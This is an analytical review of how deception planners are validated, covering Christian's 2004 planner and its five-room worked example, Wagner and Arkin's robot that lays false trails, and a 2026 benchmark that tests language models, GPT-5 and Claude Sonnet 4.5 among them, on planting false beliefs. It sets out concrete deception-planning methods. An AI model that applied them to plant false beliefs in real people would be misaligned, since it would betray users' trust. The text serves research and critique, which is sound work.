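# Evaluating Deception Planners Without Real Targets

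## What a deception planner is and what validating one requires

A deception planner is an algorithm that selects statements or actions to give another agent a false belief, usually so that the agent acts as the deceiver wants. Such planners appear in military simulation, computer security and robotics. Measuring how well one works requires a target to deceive, and often no suitable target is available. Christian, who called his 2004 system a deception planner, wrote that he could not test it on real agents because he had no group of target agents.

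A planning problem in artificial intelligence consists of states (descriptions of how things stand), a starting state, actions that turn one state into another, and a goal, which is a condition on the final state. Planning means searching for a solution, a series of actions that leads from the starting state to one that meets the goal. In a car's route planner, the states are positions on the map, the actions are drives along stretches of road, and the goal is to reach the address the driver typed in.

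A deception planner works the same way, except that its states also record what somebody believes. Suppose Ann wants her flatmate Ben out of the flat from six to seven so she can let in the guests for his surprise party. She could tell him a parcel is waiting for him at a shop across town. Her plan depends on Ben believing her, wanting the parcel enough to fetch it tonight, and not looking up the delivery on his phone first. Ben is the target, and Ann's assumptions about what he knows, wants, notices and will do make up her target model.

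A deception planner needs explicit assumptions about its target, which make up a target model *M*. Given a candidate plan *π*, the planner uses *M* to compute what the target will believe after observing *π* and how the target will act on that belief. It searches for a plan that, according to *M*, leads to a false belief and a useful action, without involving the real target.

The usual definitions of deception also don't require the real target to be deceived. *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) calls an action deceptive if one expects it to create a false belief in an observer. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines strategic deception as an attempt to systematically cause false beliefs to bring about some outcome. Under either definition, Ann's message about the parcel is deceptive even if Ben doesn't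 believe it. Efficacy, meaning how often the planner's output makes the intended target believe or do what the deceiver planned, therefore needs separate evidence.

### Verification and validation

People who build models of battles, supply chains or ecosystems distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether an algorithm meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification matches the part of the world it describes. If Ann's target model includes the fact that the shop shuts at five, and her program still sends Ben there at six, verification will catch the fault. If the program meets its specification but Ben gets a text for every delivery and knows that nothing is due, the fault is in the target model, and checking the code won't reveal it.

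Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, adds that validation depends on purpose. He worked from a textbook definition under which a valid model represents its subject adequately for the purposes of a given study, and he thought many analysts focused on the representation and forgot the purpose. A target model that makes a guard in a video game behave believably may be useless for misleading an enemy headquarters. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, likewise wants the modeller to state the purpose, the performance criteria and the context before any validation starts. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue more strictly that observations can only partly confirm a model of an open system, which influences from outside the model can always affect. A person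 going about an ordinary evening is surely such a system. On either view, a claim that a planner is valid needs to specify for which targets, in which setting and by what measure.

A test can pass a bad model if it uses the wrong measure. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), an expert panel's report on how the US military tests weapons, describes a simulation of the damage that one weapon would do to a tank. Air Force testers compared its predictions with real firings, and passed it if it had given a high probability of damage to the parts that were actually damaged. They did not check whether it had given a low probability to the parts that survived, so a simulation that predicted the destruction of everything would also have passed. A test of a deception planner repeats the mistake if it counts the targets who ended up with the false belief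 but ignores how many would have held it anyway, as might happen if Ben goes out at six every Thursday. The test needs a comparison group of targets who never encounter the deceptive plan.

### Four claims about a plan that works

"The plan works" can mean at least four things, here in rising order of strength:

1. The plan works on the target model that the planner used to find it.
2. The plan works on a range of models that differ in what the target knows, wants, notices and does.
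3. The plan works on stand-in targets: programs, recruited people or language models that take the place of the intended target.
4. The plan works on the intended target.

Success on the planner's own target model is close to verification. The program searched for a plan that succeeds according to *M*, so success according to *M* mostly confirms that the search worked. Hodges warned against judging a management system by the model inside it, the easiest test the system could face, because that model, unlike the world, satisfies all of the system's assumptions.

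Testing on many models is harder to pass. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, proposed working with many plausible models when prediction and experimental validation are not possible. Ann could imagine a Ben who tracks his deliveries, a Ben who hates errands and a Ben who sends his brother instead, and keep only plans that empty the flat in every case. Her confidence then depends on how she drew up the list. If every Ben on it trusts her, for example, she has not tested whether her plans work on a Ben who doesn't. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) therefore focuses validation on the research strategy instead of the models. That strategy includes the choice of the set of models and the way the analyst samples from it.

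A stand-in target has a great advantage over a model written by the planner's author, because it can do something the author never thought of. Engineers build a simulation from what they already know, so, as the National Research Council panel pointed out, it often cannot reveal failures peculiar to real use. The panel's example is the launch unit of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile. The unit averaged 482 hours between serious failures in one laboratory test without soldiers, but only 32 hours in the first operational test, with typical troops. The panel connected the fall with more realistic handling. Its figures don't fit this explanation neatly, since an earlier laboratory test had produced only 63 hours and the average had already dropped to 89 before any troops took part. But even the fall from 89 to 32 is large, and this was hardware whose users wanted it to work. The panel thought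 modelling most feasible where users' actions make little difference to the result, as in estimating how fast a crew can unload a cargo plane, whereas in deception the result is what the target does.

Success on stand-ins may be stronger or weaker evidence than success on many models, depending on how closely the stand-ins resemble the intended target. A plan may mislead forty students and still fail on a model that describes the target fairly well.

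Only a trial on the intended target measures efficacy directly. Such a trial is hard to get, partly for a reason that applies to prediction in general. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), writing about computational models in engineering, note that modelers usually cannot observe the quantity of interest before predicting it, since otherwise they would not need the prediction.

### Why the intended target may be missing

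Deception adds a further difficulty, because there may be no real target available for testing. If an analyst simulates a hypothetical war, the enemy commander is invented, so there is nobody to mislead. If the target is real, such as an enemy headquarters, it will not cooperate, and testing the deception on it secretly would risk revealing the trick.

The remaining obstacle is consent, which arises even with friendly targets. Many plans need a naive target, one that does not expect deception, and asking permission changes what the researcher wants to measure. If Ann asks Ben whether she may lie to him on Thursday about a parcel, she can't learn anything from his reaction that day. A researcher can ask for agreement in vaguer terms, but volunteers still know that they are in an experiment. Peace might one day make an enemy commander available for interview, but it would not solve the consent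 problem.

### The reaction that closes the loop

Human deceivers cope with a doubtful target model by watching what happens. Benke and colleagues, two of whom worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, condensed earlier accounts of deception in computer security and warfare into a loop of five steps:

1. Specify the strategic goal of the deception.
2. Specify how the target should react.
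3. Decide what to hide and what to show in order to get that reaction.
4. Put this into effect with the techniques available, such as decoys or camouflage.
5. Monitor the feedback and analyse the effect on the opponent.

The deceiver repeats the cycle until the goal is reached. Ann sends her message and watches whether Ben picks up his coat. If he says that he will go tomorrow, she can add that the shop closes tonight for two weeks. She learns from his answer that her target model was wrong about his eagerness, and can repair the plan within a minute.

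In this loop a human expert supplies the predictive model of the target and picks the techniques. Benke and colleagues want to automate more of it for military simulations, and they fit it to a standard description of a fighter pilot's decisions: observe, orient, decide, act. Their additions are in the orient phase. The agent first treats its opponent as cooperative and works out which behaviour by the opponent would let the agent reach its goal. It then infers which beliefs would cause that behaviour, and looks for gaps in the opponent's perception or biases in the opponent's judgement that it could use to plant them. After acting, the agent compares events with the plan and replans if they differ too much. This is a position paper with no implementation or experiment, so it provides no evidence that the design deceives anyone.

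When the deceiver cannot observe any reaction, the fifth step is no longer possible and the plan has to succeed as first written. It depends entirely on the expert's initial picture of the target, which the deceiver can no longer correct. The deceiver also cannot tell why a plan failed. If the flat is still occupied at half past six, Ben may have missed the message, doubted it, or believed it and stayed in anyway, and each failure calls for a different repair. An empty flat does not prove that the plan worked either, since Ben may have gone out for milk. Benke and colleagues note that an agent that does not start out knowing the opportunities for deception must discover them by experimenting in its environment. It cannot learn from those experiments without seeing a reaction.

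### When validation is possible, and what to do otherwise

Some target models can be validated and some cannot. *Is It You or Your Model Talking?*, a 1992 RAND report by James Hodges and James Dewar, gives four conditions that a situation must meet before anyone can validate a model of it. The situation must be observable and measurable. Its structure must stay constant over time. Its structure must also stay constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary. Finally, it must be possible to collect ample data for testing the model's predictions.

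A single enemy commander fails all, or nearly all, of the four requirements. His beliefs are hidden, he becomes warier after discovering a deception, his response may depend on a tip-off or poor sleep that no model includes, and the operation happens only once. A planner aimed at thousands of similar people, each of whom encounters it only once, is much easier to validate. The researcher can record what they do, though their beliefs remain harder to measure. Fresh targets replace those who have learned, and there are enough people to average out influences the model omits.

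For models that fail these conditions, or that nobody has tested, Hodges had a blunt name. A "bad model" is one that data contradict or that is grossly implausible in some respect, or else one that data neither support nor contradict. Most target models are probably of the untested sort. He held that such a model still has six legitimate uses:

- to condense data or give people a reason to collect better data;
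- to drive part of an automatic system;
- to support an argument *a fortiori* (from a case that is harder or easier than the real one);
- to help people think up hypotheses;
- to illustrate an idea that somebody wants to sell;
- to train people in a particular behaviour.

Each use of a model has its own standard, which often involves no comparison between the model and reality. Hodges describes a program for scheduling repairs at Air Force depots. Decades of data contradicted its model of part failures, but early results suggested that it scheduled repairs as advertised. He thought this was what counted, provided the evaluators measured the whole system's performance under conditions close to actual use. A planner with a crude target model could be justified in the same way, but only by measuring its performance on real targets. The standard is lower for a model that helps people think. Benke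 and colleagues hope that their model will turn up new deceptive tactics for analysts to study, and they don't need a validated target model for that, though they would need one to claim that a tactic will work.

The *a fortiori* argument matters most when no target is available. Hodges's example is JANUS, a combat simulation that favored exotic weapons more than real combat would. Failure in JANUS was therefore a good reason to reject a weapon, but success there was not enough reason to buy one. In the same way, if the parcel plan fails on an imaginary Ben who believes every word Ann says, she can drop it. To recommend a plan, she would need it to succeed on an imaginary Ben who is harder to deceive than the real one. Such a Ben is difficult to define because targets do not line up on one scale from easy to hard. A sharp-eyed target may see through a forged delivery slip, while a careless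 one may never notice the slip and so never form the false belief. The worst case depends on the plan, so anyone who claims to have tested against it has to show that the target they used was the worst case for that plan.

Researchers who lack the intended target have mostly used three substitutes. A simulation runs the planner against a program that plays the target. A formal guarantee is a statement about the planner's output, proved under stated assumptions about the target. A proxy task replaces deceiving the intended target with a task that can be measured. In much of the work that Benke and colleagues review, a deception is judged by how much it lowers the accuracy of a goal-recognition model, a program that infers an agent's goal from its actions.

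## Christian's deception planner of 2004 and its missing target agents

Christian's master's thesis at North Carolina State University, *Strategic Deception in Agents*, describes a program that chooses what to tell a target so that the target, while pursuing its own goals, does something the deceiver wants. R. Michael Young supervised the thesis and co-wrote the 2004 conference version, which has the same title. The two worked together on programs that generate stories, and Christian's opening example resembles a thriller plot.

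Danielle's car has broken down, and she is walking to a gas station to phone for a tow truck. A passer-by, who is a serial killer, tells her that the station's phone is out of order but that she can use the one in his house. Danielle wants her car towed, which Christian calls her planning goal. The killer's ulterior goal is to have Danielle in his house. She would not adopt that goal if he told her about it, so he has to make going to his house look like the best way to get her car towed.

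The candidate plan, the one he wants her to choose, is to walk to his house and phone from there. Walking on to the gas station is a competing plan because it would get the car towed without bringing her into the house. He blocks it by lying about the station's phone. His own phone doesn't work, but he can safely lie about that because she can only find out once she is inside.

### The target model

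Christian's planner takes as input the actual state of the world, the ulterior goals and a target model. The target model has seven parts:

- The goals are the conditions that the target wants to bring about, such as a towed car.
- The operators are the kinds of action open to the target. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the target can act, and effects, which hold afterwards.
- The knowledge set contains facts of which the target is certain. It will not believe a lie about any of them.
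- The belief set contains facts that the target accepts until somebody tells it otherwise.
- The plan metric is the measure by which the target prefers one plan to another. In the thesis this is always the number of steps, and shorter is better.
- The observation rules list what the target notices and when. A rule might state that a target in a room sees everything in that room.
- The control cycle is the order in which the target plans, looks and acts.

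If a fact is in neither the target's knowledge set nor its belief set, the target will believe whatever the deceiver says about it. In Christian's formal definition, both sets contain only true facts, so the target starts out ignorant of some facts but has no false beliefs, and any it later holds come from the deceiver.

The control cycle runs as follows:

1. The target adds the deceiver's statements to its beliefs and drops any beliefs that conflict with them.
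2. It makes the best plan it can for its own goals.
3. Before each step, it observes whatever the observation rules allow.
4. If an observation contradicts something the deceiver said, or if a precondition of the next action seems to be false, it stops.
5. Otherwise it performs the action and goes back to step 3.

The planner outputs a set of statements, some true and some false. For these statements to solve the problem, the target's best plan must at some point make all the ulterior goals true at once, and no lie may come to light before then. There must also be no other plan as short, because the target could choose it instead.

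### Five rooms and a key

Christian works through one small example in full. It has five rooms and four doors:

```
start room --- room A --- room B --- goal room
                 |
             trap room
```

The target is in the start room and wants to be in the goal room with a key. The deceiver wants the target to be in the trap room with the key (the trap room is called "ug-room" in the thesis, for "ulterior goal"). The key is in room A, but the target doesn't know that. The target correctly believes that all four doors exist, but would change its mind about any of them if told otherwise. It always knows where it is and what it is carrying, and when it enters a room it sees what is there and which rooms are adjacent.

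To find a candidate plan, Christian modified an existing planner called LPG. LPG starts from an incomplete plan and picks a condition that the plan still needs. It tries out the actions that would supply the condition, scores each of the resulting plans and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Christian added two terms to the score. Leaving out the weights, it becomes:

*cost = 1 + unmet preconditions + conflicts between actions + distance to the ulterior goals + exposure of lies*

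The distance to an ulterior goal is the smallest number of actions that would link it to something the plan still needs. If no chain of actions links them, the distance is infinite and the planner drops the plan. A deceiver therefore can't get the target to fetch a key the target has no use for. The exposure term estimates how many extra steps it would take to keep the target from seeing the truth too early.

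In the example, the planner first considers how the target could enter the goal room. Going through the trap room needs an extra step, so LPG's original score puts it slightly behind the alternatives, at 12.50 against 12.38. But the trap room is where the deceiver wants the target, so this option has a distance of 1, while the others have a distance of 2. Adding these distances makes the trap room the cheapest way in. (The printout in the thesis's appendix has different figures, 7.50 against 9.62, but the same winner.)

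The planner then works backwards. The target can move from the start room to room A, and from there to the trap room, without being lied to. The plan also needs a door from the trap room to the goal room. There is no such door and no action would create one, so the planner adds a lie that the door exists. The target will see that the door is missing when it enters the trap room, but by then it is where the deceiver wants it, provided the target has the key. The planner compares eight ways of fitting the key pickup into the plan and chooses the most efficient, which is for the target to take the key while passing through room A.

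The candidate plan now has four steps: go to room A, take the key, go to the trap room, and go to the goal room. The target will never complete the last step, but the deceiver doesn't need it to.

Next, the planner looks for competing plans by running ordinary LPG on what the target would believe. It finds one that is just as short: go to room A, take the key, go to room B, go to the goal room. To block this plan, it must deny a fact the plan depends on. Denying that there is a door between rooms A and B would fail, because the target will see that door from room A. The door between room B and the goal room is visible only from those two rooms, and the target will reach the trap room before either of them. So the planner adds a lie that this door does not exist.

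The deceiver ends up with three statements to make:

- The key is in room A. This is true, and the target needs it because without knowing where the key is it cannot form the candidate plan.
- The trap room has a door to the goal room. This is a lie. Without it the trap room would be a dead end, and no sensible plan would pass through it.
- Room B has no door to the goal room. This is also a lie. Without it the target could just as well go through room B.

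According to the model, the target picks up the key, walks into the trap room, sees that there is no door to the goal room and stops.

### A control cycle that never ran

That ending is a prediction, because no person or program received the three statements. Christian wrote down the control cycle to specify how he assumed a target would behave, and he notes that the planner never runs an implementation of it. The printout includes lines stating that the plan achieves the ulterior goals and lies successfully, but these are results of the planner's checks on its own plan. The example therefore supports only the weakest claim about a plan, that it works on the target model used to find it.

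Christian assumes that the target has a perfect planner and always finds a shortest plan, but his own program uses LPG, which is faster but doesn't guarantee a shortest plan. If LPG misses a shorter competing plan, the target will find it and follow it instead. Christian accepted this risk because human deceivers overlook alternatives too.

The printout is a reason to take the gap seriously. After adding the lie about room B, the program searched once more for competing plans. According to Christian's text, this search returns the candidate plan, which is now the shortest. But in the printout, the search reaches its limit without finding any plan, and the program reports "Current solution is successful." The candidate plan was still possible in the situation being searched, so either the program had excluded it or the search failed to find it. The printout doesn't show which. If the search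 failed, the program treated that failure as proof that no competing plan existed.

With only five rooms, a reader can check the plan by eye, which nobody could do in a world with hundreds. Once the target believes that room B has no door to the goal room, every route it knows there passes through the trap room, so the plan is correct under the model.

Running the control cycle would have been an easy improvement. It takes about a page of pseudocode, and in a small world an exhaustive search can serve as the perfect planner. The test would have caught any competing plan that LPG missed, along with programming errors in the part that keeps lies hidden. It would still have been verification, and would not have shown how people respond.

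Christian concludes more broadly that the algorithm produces the desired output "in a significant number of cases". He doesn't report how many problems he tried or how many the planner solved, so the claim is hard to weigh. Success here means only that the program found a set of statements. He did not expect it to solve every problem because deception planning is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases quickly.

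### What has to be true of the target

The planner determines which false beliefs the target needs to hold, but not whether the target would accept them. Christian assumes that somebody has already identified which facts the deceiver can lie about. This leaves out much of what makes a deception hard. The planner also treats each lie separately, although lies that are believable one at a time may not be believable together. Danielle might accept that the phone at the gas station is broken. If the stranger adds that the phones at the diner, the motel and the church are broken too, she will probably start to doubt him. The part of the program that blocks competing plans puts no limit on the number of denials.

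Christian suggested that another program could help make the lies convincing, and a candidate already existed. De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003) present Mouth of Truth in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* It is a simulator that selects statements by modelling their effect on the receiver's mind. It links beliefs by probability, so a person who is convinced it has just rained will probably also believe that the ground is wet. They applied it to a simplified version of Turing's imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person, and report that an evaluation study supported their method and led them to revise part of it. Christian's planner never had a test that could have led him to revise it. GOLEM, an older system that Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis (1998) introduced in *Deceiving in GOLEM*, is closer in purpose to Christian's planner. In Christian's description,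 two agents build towers from toy blocks, and one can lie about her abilities to get the other's help. GOLEM does not use a model of the target's goals and beliefs to shape the lies, which Christian wanted his planner to do. He mentions no evaluation of GOLEM.

The assumption that the target plans optimally is harder to judge. Christian thought it put his planner at a disadvantage, and it does with competing plans, because an optimal target will find every shortcut that the deceiver failed to block. But it also helps the deceiver, because an optimal target is certain to find the candidate plan. A real person might never think of going through the trap room, or might wander into room B out of curiosity. A target that plans badly can therefore be harder to steer, so success against an optimal target doesn't imply success against an ordinary one.

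Other designers started from the mistakes people make in reasoning. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) describes the lying machine, a 2010 program that tries to persuade an audience with arguments that may be invalid. The program separately calculates what the audience should conclude by correct reasoning and what the audience will probably conclude given the errors that a psychological theory predicts. Christian's planner does not make the second calculation.

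Finally, Christian assumes that one discovered lie ends the target's trust in everything the deceiver has said, even if the lie had no bearing on the candidate plan. This is cautious, since a real target may put a false statement down to an honest mistake. But it also favours the deceiver, because an undetected lie carries no penalty and the target never grows suspicious without proof. *Counterplanning Deceptions*, which concerns software for misleading computer intruders, accounts for the likelihood that an attacker will realise they are being deceived and leave. That seems closer to how suspicion works, though it requires estimating that likelihood.

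A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how doubts about a target model compound. Suppose a plan depends on five assumptions: the target believes the statements, has the goals the model assigns to it, finds the candidate plan, prefers short plans, and notices only what the observation rules allow. If each assumption is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

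The probability that all five assumptions hold depends on whether they fail independently. It would be 90% if they always failed together and 50% if no two ever failed together. None of these figures measures the plan's efficacy, since a target may walk into the trap room for reasons the model leaves out. Still, someone who is fairly confident of each part of a target model may have little reason to be confident of the whole.

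### Why Christian thought testing was difficult

In a short section near the end of the thesis, Christian gives three reasons why testing is difficult, some better than others.

Christian wrote that "there is no group of target agents to deceive" because the situation is hypothetical. He had not built the planner for any particular target. The uses he imagined included stalling a criminal while a program alerts the police, delaying a guest of honour before a surprise party, and steering characters in a story. Without an intended target, efficacy has no definite meaning, because a plan that fools a story character may not fool a criminal.

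Even without its intended targets, the planner could have been tested on stand-ins, either a program running the control cycle or people. An experimenter could have given volunteers the map of the five rooms and the three statements, then counted how many carried the key into the trap room. A comparison group would have learned only where the key was. Volunteers playing a game may expect tricks, so the result would not carry over directly to a real deception, but it would have shown whether people choose routes as the target model predicts.

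Christian's next reason is that the shared collections of problems researchers usually use to compare planners contain no targets, beliefs or ulterior goals. Somebody would have to add them, and Christian points out that how they fit together affects how likely a deception plan is to exist.

In the rooms example, changing one line of the problem can turn success into failure. If the door between room B and the goal room were in the target's knowledge set instead of its belief set, the planner could not deny it and the competing plan would remain available. If the target could see from room A that the trap room had no door to the goal room, it would stop in room A before picking up the key. A success rate on converted problems would therefore depend on the person who converted them as well as on the algorithm. This is an obstacle to fair comparison, but generating problems at random by a published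 rule would reduce it, and Christian later proposed roughly that.

His remaining reason is that a deception plan may not be equivalent to a lie that would convince a more complex agent, such as a human. Christian classifies this as a verification problem, but it is a validation problem. It is the most serious of the three because better software would not remove it. Even a planner that never missed a competing plan would still start from someone else's list of believable lies and from a target that ranks plans by length.

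Christian argued that the algorithm was new enough to deserve interest without verification, and that empirical testing would become critical once there were competing techniques to compare. That is a fair position for a thesis that introduces a method, but it leaves the planner's effectiveness unmeasured.

### The tests he proposed

Christian described three experiments for others to carry out and acknowledged that he had not run them. None involves anyone acting as the target.

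One option is a randomised suite of problems that would differ in the size of the search, the target's knowledge, the number of ulterior goals, and the ratios of deception plans to competing plans and of long candidate plans to short ones. Christian also wanted some handmade cases designed to fool the planner's scoring. Such a suite could support a claim about how often the planner finds a correct set of statements within a given time on problems of this kind.

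The claim would need an independent check on the answers. Otherwise, a run that ended like the one in the printout would count as a success even if a competing plan remained. For small problems, an exhaustive search can provide that check and also distinguish problems that have no solution from those where the planner missed one. Christian's proposal would vary the target from problem to problem, but the planner would presumably receive an accurate model each time. To test how well plans work when the model is wrong, an experimenter would have to give the planner a model of one target and run its statements on another. Other researchers later built a randomised suite of belief-inducing tasks.

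Another proposal compares the planner with human deceivers. A participant would read about a situation and invent manipulative lies, while the planner would receive a formal description of the same situation. The experimenter would then compare the number and type of statements each produced. This could support the claim that the planner deceives as people do, a useful trait in a program meant to write believable stories. It could not show that the lies work, since the participant's lies might be poor ones. The comparison would also be somewhat uneven, because a person can flatter, hurry or frighten Danielle, while the planner can only assert or deny facts in its input.

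Bitan, Nahari and colleagues (2016) made a related comparison for Virtual-Suspect, a program that plays the suspect so that inexperienced police officers can practise interrogation. In experiments with 24 subjects, they found its behaviour similar to that of a person playing the same part. This is relevant evidence for a training tool, because trainees need a realistic suspect, but it doesn't establish that the program's answers would deceive an experienced interrogator. The person was also acting, so the experiments didn't compare the program with a real suspect.

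A comparison of this kind would reveal more about efficacy if the experimenter also gave the planner's statements to some volunteers and the human deceivers' statements to others, then recorded what each group did. The experimenter could then compare the planner's success rate with the human deceivers' rate.

Christian's last proposal is to have people who know the situation read the planner's statements and judge whether those statements would make the target act as desired. Of his tests, only this one addresses plausibility directly, and it could support the claim that the statements seem convincing to an informed outsider. But the raters know that there is a deceiver and what the deceiver wants, while Danielle knows neither. They may think a lie is transparent because they already know it is false, or find a plan clever and overestimate how often it would work.

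Bad ratings could be more useful than good ones, as long as raters explain them. Approval from every rater would only show that none of them had thought of a way for the plan to fail. A rater who objects might point out that Danielle could knock on another door, or that she would see from the street that the house has no phone line. In the first case the target model lacks a competing plan, and in the second it lacks an observation rule. Christian could add both to the model and run the planner again.

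## Tests on targets scripted by the experimenters

Unlike Christian, later researchers tested deception planners on targets, but in two of the clearest cases they had written the rules for how those targets form beliefs. In one, a robot hides and lays a false trail for another robot. In the other, language models and human volunteers try to plant beliefs in simulated characters who believe whatever they see.

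### How the hiding robot decides to deceive

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, imagine a valuable robot on a military base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide, and it can improve its chances by leaving misleading signs of where it went. It first uses a test from Wagner and Arkin (2009) to check whether the situation warrants deception.

The robot starts with a table of what it and the other party would each gain or lose from every combination of their actions. From the table it calculates interdependence, which is how much each party's result depends on what the other does, and correspondence, which is how well their interests agree, from −1 for pure opponents to 1 for perfect teammates. Deception makes sense when interdependence is high and correspondence is low. The robot has no reason to mislead the soldiers if their search can't affect it, and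 it does better by telling them the truth if they want what it wants.

Wagner and Arkin tried this test on five standard situations from game theory, with thresholds of 0.49 for interdependence and −0.33 for correspondence. The test allowed deception between competitors and ruled it out between teammates, as most people would. This result depended partly on the thresholds, since pure competition has an interdependence of exactly 0.5 in their table, and a threshold of 0.51 would have ruled out deception in games like poker. They acknowledge that psychological experiments would be needed to show that people draw the line in the same place.

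They also generated 1,000 tables of random payoffs, of which 191 warranted deception. A simulated agent that deceived in those cases earned significantly more than one that never deceived, even when a fifth of its deceptions failed. But the failure rate was an input to the simulation. In the condition with perfect deception, the target was programmed to always act on the false picture. The experiment therefore estimates the value of a successful deception but not how often deception succeeds.

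### How it chooses a false trail

Suppose there are three corridors and the robot has hidden in the left one. A seeker that knew this would value searching the left corridor at 10, for finding the robot, and each of the others at −10, for searching the wrong place. The robot tries to make the seeker believe the opposite values, which it calculates by subtracting 20 from the left corridor's value and adding 20 to each of the others.

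Next it looks for a signal that would produce something close to those values. Its target model treats the hider's location as the cause of three kinds of evidence: heat, sound and tracks. For each false signal available, the hider calculates where the seeker would then expect to find it. In Wagner and Arkin's worked example, all three kinds of evidence point to the right corridor, and the seeker's probability for that corridor comes out at 93.1%. The figure is what one gets if each piece of evidence makes the right corridor three times as likely as either of the others:

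*(3 × 3 × 3) / (3 × 3 × 3 + 1 + 1) = 27/29 ≈ 93.1%*

The hider multiplies the payoffs by these probabilities, so searching the right corridor now looks worth about 9.3 to the seeker and searching the left one only about 0.3. It compares the results for all the signals and picks the signal whose results are closest to the desired values.

### Hide-and-seek in simulation and on the floor

In the simulated game, the seeker could search only one corridor. It had no sensors or some combination of an infrared sensor, a microphone and a camera, which makes eight types of seeker. Before hiding, the hider could ask up to three questions, such as whether the seeker had a camera, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The hider then used heat, sound or tracks to draw the seeker to the wrong place.

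The seeker went to the wrong corridor in 78% of runs when the hider asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions. Wagner and Arkin conclude that knowing more about the target makes deception more effective, which is true in this game. But a seeker choosing at random would miss the hider two times in three, and the seekers without sensors did miss it about 66% of the time. A hider that asked nothing therefore gained only about 11 percentage points by deceiving the seeker.

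One can also predict most of the result without running the simulation. Assume that the hider lays one kind of evidence and that a seeker able to sense it always follows it. A hider that knows the seeker's sensors can then mislead seven of the eight types every time, while the type without sensors guesses wrong two times in three. The expected success rate is 7/8 + (1/8 × 2/3), or 95.8%. A hider that knows nothing about the seeker's sensors picks evidence that half the types can sense, so its expected rate is 83%, at the edge of the reported margin of error. The simulation confirmed that the software worked, but the benefit of the questions came from how the seekers were scripted.

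(The reported margins, ±5 points at 78% and ±3 at 95%, are too narrow for the thirty runs per level that Wagner and Arkin describe. They would fit about 240 runs, which is thirty for each type of seeker.)

Wagner and Arkin warned that a high success rate may reflect "a weak mark", their term for a target that is easy to fool. They left out a control algorithm because a weak control would be just as misleading. As precautions, they varied the seekers and kept both robots from learning between rounds. They said they aimed to study how knowledge of the target affects deception, more than to prove that their algorithm could deceive.

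The experiment with physical robots was less predictable. Two small wheeled robots played the hider and the seeker, and coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. Each robot first drove to every hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell over. To deceive the seeker, the hider drove towards one hiding place, knocking over the markers the seeker would associate with that place, and then turned off to another.

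Because the robots practised separately, the hider's model of the seeker differed slightly from the actual seeker. When only the red marker was down, the seeker's practice runs gave a 94% probability that the hider was in the centre, while the hider's own runs gave 85%. Both figures favour the centre, so the difference did no harm here.

The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials, which is weak evidence by itself because a seeker guessing at random would do at least as badly about 30% of the time. In seven trials the hider knocked over the wrong markers, and all five failures were among them. In the other 13, the hider left the false trail as planned and the seeker went wrong every time, which would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The planning therefore worked against this seeker, and the failures came from errors in the hider's driving.

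Georgia Tech, where both men worked, announced in 2010 that the results applied to robots' interactions with people as well as with other robots, because the research had treated deception in general terms. No person was a target in any of these experiments. A soldier who found one fallen marker on an otherwise tidy floor might wonder who had left it there, but the seeker could not.

### Characters who believe what they see

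Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) replaced the single seeker with a large set of problems, much as Christian had proposed. Their paper, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, aims to measure whether a language model can plan actions that give others particular beliefs. The test, NCP-ExploreToM, gives the solver a list of goals such as "Olivia believes the laptop is in the desk drawer". The solver can't tell Olivia anything. It can only move people between rooms, move objects between rooms and containers, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge.

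The program that tracks the characters' beliefs comes from ExploreToM, a generator of stories for testing how well language models follow who knows what (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, 2024). The program stores the actual state of the world, what each character believes about it, and what each character believes about the others' beliefs. After every action, it updates the beliefs of everyone who was in the room. Anyone who was elsewhere keeps their old beliefs and assumes that nothing has changed.

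Slater and colleagues told their human participants in plain words that a person in a room sees everything that happens there, and that a person who comes back into a room sees its current state, except for the insides of containers.

One of their practice tasks has three conditions: Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the desk drawer, the laptop must actually be in the filing cabinet, and Olivia must be in the conference room. If everyone and everything starts in the conference room, the following plan works:

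| Action | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches | Drawer | Drawer |
| Send Olivia to a room of her own | Drawer | Drawer |
| Move the laptop to the filing cabinet | Filing cabinet | Drawer |
| Bring Olivia back | Filing cabinet | Drawer |

The solver must send Olivia out before moving the laptop, because otherwise she sees the move and her belief changes. When she returns, she keeps her false belief only because the drawer is closed. If the laptop had been lying on the table, she would notice that it was gone.

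Harder goals concern beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Liam is in the room throughout and sees Olivia leave before the laptop moves. He then correctly believes that she has a false belief about where it is. To make Liam wrong about Olivia's belief, the solver could send Liam out and move the laptop while Olivia watches. Liam would still think that she believes the laptop is in the drawer.

Sclar and colleagues had a person check 100 of the tracker's answers about their stories, and the person agreed with 99. So the tracker gives the answers a careful reader would give about a character in a simple story. The check did not test whether a real person in Olivia's position would form those beliefs.

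### The tasks and the results

Slater and colleagues built 24 basic goals by combining six patterns of true and false belief with four subjects: a person's room, an object's room, an object's container and an object's property. They used all 24, along with 64 pairs and 32 triples, for 120 goals. Each goal appeared in five settings (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception), making 600 tasks, of which 440 required at least one false belief.

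Six language models attempted every task. Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each, so every task had one human attempt. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the results don't describe the models of 2026. The table's true-belief percentages are calculated from the variances and differences that Slater and colleagues report.

| Solver | Model version | False-belief tasks solved | True-belief tasks solved |
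|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 80% | 88% |
| People | | 55% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 48% | 64% |
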